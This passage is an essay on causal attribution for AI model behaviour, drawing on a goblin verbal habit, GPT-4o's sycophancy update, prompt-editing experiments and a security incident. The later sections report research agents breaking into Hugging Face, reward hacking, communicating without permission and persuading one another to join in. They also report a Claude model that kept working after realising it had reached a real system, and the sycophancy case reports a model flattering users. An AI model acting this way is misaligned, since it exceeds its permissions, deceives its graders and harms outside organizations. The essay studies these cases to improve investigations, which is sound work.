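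By these figures, an answer in the Nerdy setting contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as an answer elsewhere. Chance can't explain a ratio like that, but factors other than the reward might. The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language and described the world as strange, so a model trained without the reward might also have mentioned goblins when given them. People who chose the setting may also have asked about different things from other users.

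The audit of the reward is the strongest part of the case, because rewarding mentions of goblins in reinforcement learning is a known way to get more of them. OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the advantage. The smallest number of datasets that yields the reported 76.2 percent is 21, with the reward favoring the creature words in 16. If the reward were equally likely to favor or disfavor those words in each dataset, it would favor them in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3 percent of the time. That probability doesn't account for OpenAI having picked out this reward because it stood out from others.

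Answers that mentioned goblins may also have differed in other ways, such as being more playful throughout. OpenAI could check this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in each answer and rescoring it, which requires no training.

The evidence that the habit spread is weaker. OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy instructions, so the parallel rise in other answers suggests that the model carried the habit over to them. But something else in the same training run could have raised both rates. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's answers, including its verbal habits, as fine-tuning examples. Once GPT-5.5's examples contained goblins, removing the reward from its training might not have prevented the habit. The reward might still have been necessary in the sense that the examples would have contained fewer goblins if no earlier model had received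 it. Here too, "without the reward" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether the reward is removed from GPT-5.5's training or from that of earlier models.

The interventions provide little evidence about whether the reward caused the habit. Retiring the Nerdy setting changed the instructions given to a finished model. If other answers stayed as they were, mentions of goblins should have fallen by about two-thirds whether the reward or the instructions had caused them. The changes to training can't isolate the reward's effect either, because OpenAI also filtered out the words themselves. That filter should lead to a later model that doesn't mention goblins, whatever caused the habit.

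Even so, the explanation is credible. The habit is peculiar enough that few other causes come to mind, and monotonicity is a reasonable assumption for a reward that directly favors the behavior. OpenAI could test the claim by repeating post-training from one base model, say four times with the reward and four times without it. If every model trained with the reward mentioned goblins more often than every model trained without it, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

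Such a test might also show that the choice of creature was partly luck. A reward for whimsy could reinforce whichever odd word the model happened to produce early in training. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal habits too, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The claim that the reward produced a habit of mentioning creatures is therefore safer than the claim that another run would have settled on goblins.

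### Why successive versions are not reruns

GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with the Nerdy setting. This is good evidence that the Nerdy instructions alone did not produce the habit. Counting GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as three training runs that had the suspected cause and failed would go beyond this evidence.

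A new version of a model usually differs from the last in many ways, any of which could affect how often it mentions goblins. The 25 encoders that Sellam and colleagues trained, by contrast, differed only in their seeds. Rates measured in a product also depend on what users ask and which settings they choose, and both can change between launches.

Successive versions also aren't independent if developers train new models on the answers of old ones. Suppose half of all runs with the reward would produce the habit. Three independent models would then all have it one time in eight. But if the second and third models learn it from the first, all three have it whenever the first does, which is half the time, so three models with the habit are no better evidence about the reward than one.

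A comparison with versions from before the reward has the same weakness, because those versions also lacked every other change OpenAI had made since.

### An update with several suspected causes

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

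OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on May 2 and is more tentative. The update had combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's "early assessment", each of these may have contributed to the sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

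OpenAI's return to the earlier version lets us compare two real models, and the comparison supports the claim that the update as a whole caused the sycophancy. However, OpenAI says that each such update involves new post-training, so the random choices made in training differed between the two models, as did the recipe. OpenAI also describes only one model from each recipe. The comparison therefore can't show how often the new recipe would produce a sycophantic model, or which of the changes mattered.

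The rollback is little evidence of what each separate change did. The ratings reward may be enough to make the model sycophantic, with the other changes irrelevant. Or the model may become sycophantic only when the ratings reward, the memory change and the fresher data are combined.

| Change removed from the update | If the ratings reward is enough | If it takes all three changes |
|---|---|---|
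| Ratings reward | no sycophancy | no sycophancy |
| Memory change | sycophancy | no sycophancy |
| Fresher data | sycophancy | no sycophancy |
| All three (the rollback) | no sycophancy | no sycophancy |

If the failure requires all three changes, each has a probability of necessity (PN) of 1, so nobody can divide the blame into shares that add up to 100 percent. A full test would cover all eight combinations of the changes, which at four runs each comes to 32 post-training runs.

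OpenAI may already have had some of the models it needed. It often tests changes separately before combining them, and in this case each had looked beneficial by itself. But it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so those results provide little evidence about whether a single change was enough to cause it. If OpenAI kept the trial models, it could measure their sycophancy without further training. It could also check how often the ratings reward favored the more flattering of two answers, in an audit similar to the one it later ran on the Nerdy reward. OpenAI reports no figures of either kind.

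### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on one unreleased research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that reinforcement learning had rewarded agents for complex forms of cheating, which "may have contributed" to similar behavior in the test. Agents had also begun to communicate without permission during training. OpenAI believes they generalized this behavior from exercises in which they were supposed to work together.

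The evidence comes from a search of old training records, including the agents' written reasoning. Attempts to probe the computer systems around a task became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI adds in its technical report on the incident that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI also describes specific episodes in which an agent cheated and received a reward.

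Like the audit of the Nerdy reward, the rewarded episodes show that training could have strengthened the behavior. They don't show how much it did, since OpenAI does not say how often similar attempts went unrewarded. The rising rates are also ambiguous, because agents generally become more capable during training and might probe their surroundings more for that reason alone.

OpenAI had also adjusted its search to detect the kinds of behavior seen in the incident. This makes precedents easier to find but doesn't show that they contributed to the incident. A useful control would be to run the same search on the training records of models that behaved well in the same test. If cheating had risen just as much in their training, the rise could not explain why this model behaved differently.

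The number of agents involved is weak evidence about training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and it attributes about 95 percent of the activity to the one research model. The agents are therefore closer to 700 answers from one model than to 700 training runs, and the answers weren't independent, because the agents persuaded one another to join in.

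The two organizations also describe the agents' motives differently. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions a primary driver, though it also describes agents trying to work out how they would be graded. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader rather than steal answers. If METR is right, training episodes in which an agent deceived a grader are more relevant precedents than episodes in which it found an answer online.

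METR did not investigate how the behavior arose in training, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question. On July 28, the day before that agreement, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and search the training data for similar behavior. For the most thorough investigations, it also recommended ablation tests, in which researchers remove parts of the training data and study the effect.

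During the investigation, METR could not ask the research model any new questions because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it as a precaution. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. The lack of access ruled out even experiments that did not require retraining.

### An account that blames the setup

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has attributed some similar incidents mainly to its test conditions. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found that in six of them, Claude models had reached the real systems of three organizations. The models' prompt described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

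The configuration error was almost certainly necessary for what happened, since without it the models would have had no ready route to those organizations. This is a token-level claim about the six runs and doesn't depend on how training might have gone. But the error doesn't explain everything the models did. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 4.7 continued with its task after recognizing that it had probably reached a real system. A differently trained model might have stopped there, so the error and something in training could both have been necessary.

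The figures also don't show how likely a Claude model is to continue in that position. The relevant rate is the share of runs that continued among those in which a real system was within reach, rather than six in 141,006.

### Changing the prompt of a finished model

An investigator can study whether the prompt or setting caused a behavior without training anything, by changing the prompt or setting for the same finished model and seeing whether the behavior changes. Randomness in training doesn't affect this comparison. She can average out randomness in the sampled answers, or hold it fixed if the developer stored the sampling noise.

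Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this kind of experiment:

1. Collect 30 answers from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts.
2. Have a second AI model read the answers and pick out unexpected behavior.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collect new answers each time, and measure how often the behavior occurs.
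4. Have a separate AI judge rate how well the results support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short program that picks a random number. The program could return any whole number from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the program's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 answers.

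These rates support a token-level claim about a single wrong answer. With p = 26/30 and q = 1/30, PN is at least (26 − 1)/26, or 0.96. The investigator can say that the model would very probably have avoided this particular error if the inputs had had other names. Thirty answers per version leave some uncertainty, but she can easily collect more, since a whole investigation costs only $1 or $2.

Prompt experiments can mislead in some of the same ways as training experiments. An edit may change several things at once, and some behavior is so unstable that any edit alters it. For example, a trivial rewording can change the main character of a story from Sarah to Anna. Karvonen and colleagues filtered such cases out of their main tests, along with results that didn't reproduce. Harmless edits of a similar size would reveal this instability, as with replays of training.

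After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models compromise computer systems during the cybersecurity tasks. It reports that the rate "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This is strong evidence that the test conditions mattered, though OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together. It doesn't make the training explanation less likely, because a model may misbehave only when training has given it a tendency to do so and the situation allows that tendency to show.

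The goblin case shows where experiments on a finished model stop being informative:

| | With Nerdy instructions | Without Nerdy instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained with the reward | test the existing model | test the existing model |
| Model trained without the reward | train a new model | train a new model |

An investigator can measure the effect of the instructions on this model by comparing the two entries in the top row. To measure the effect of the reward, she has to compare a model from the top row with one from the bottom row, which she can't obtain by prompting the existing model. The same limit applies to the instruction OpenAI added to its coding tool, Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, it barred GPT-5.5 from mentioning creatures unless the user's request clearly called for them. If the model stops mentioning goblins, the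 instruction works, but that doesn't show why the model mentioned them before.

Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations do not cover the training data behind a behavior. In one case, a model converting a user's code to MATLAB, a technical programming language, replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts, but never when asked for either of two other languages. The experiments therefore identify the request for MATLAB as the trigger. Perhaps the training data contained many MATLAB examples that plot sine waves, but the researchers did not test this.

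Prompt experiments can still test what a model's written reasoning suggests about its motives. Karvonen and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning and found many behaviors whose causes were hard to predict even from that reasoning, including some where it was misleading. The accounts of the agents' motives at Hugging Face rely heavily on such reasoning. If the agents attacked to learn how the grader worked, explaining the grader to them at the start should make attacks less common. Researchers with access to the model could try this in a sealed copy of the test.

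Asking a model to explain itself is not a reliable way to learn why it behaved as it did. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. Each model, given the same training, predicted the effects on the other model's answers just as well as that model did, so there was no sign that either had special knowledge of itself.

People and AI models can also invent plausible explanations of how training caused a behavior without much evidence. Karvonen and colleagues discuss a published case in which a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The researchers who studied it blamed fine-tuning examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. Claude Opus could guess this cause from a description of the behavior alone. The guess may well be right, but an explanation this easy to think of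 needs more support than its plausibility. Retraining the model with the mismatched examples corrected, and a few times with them left in, would provide much stronger evidence.
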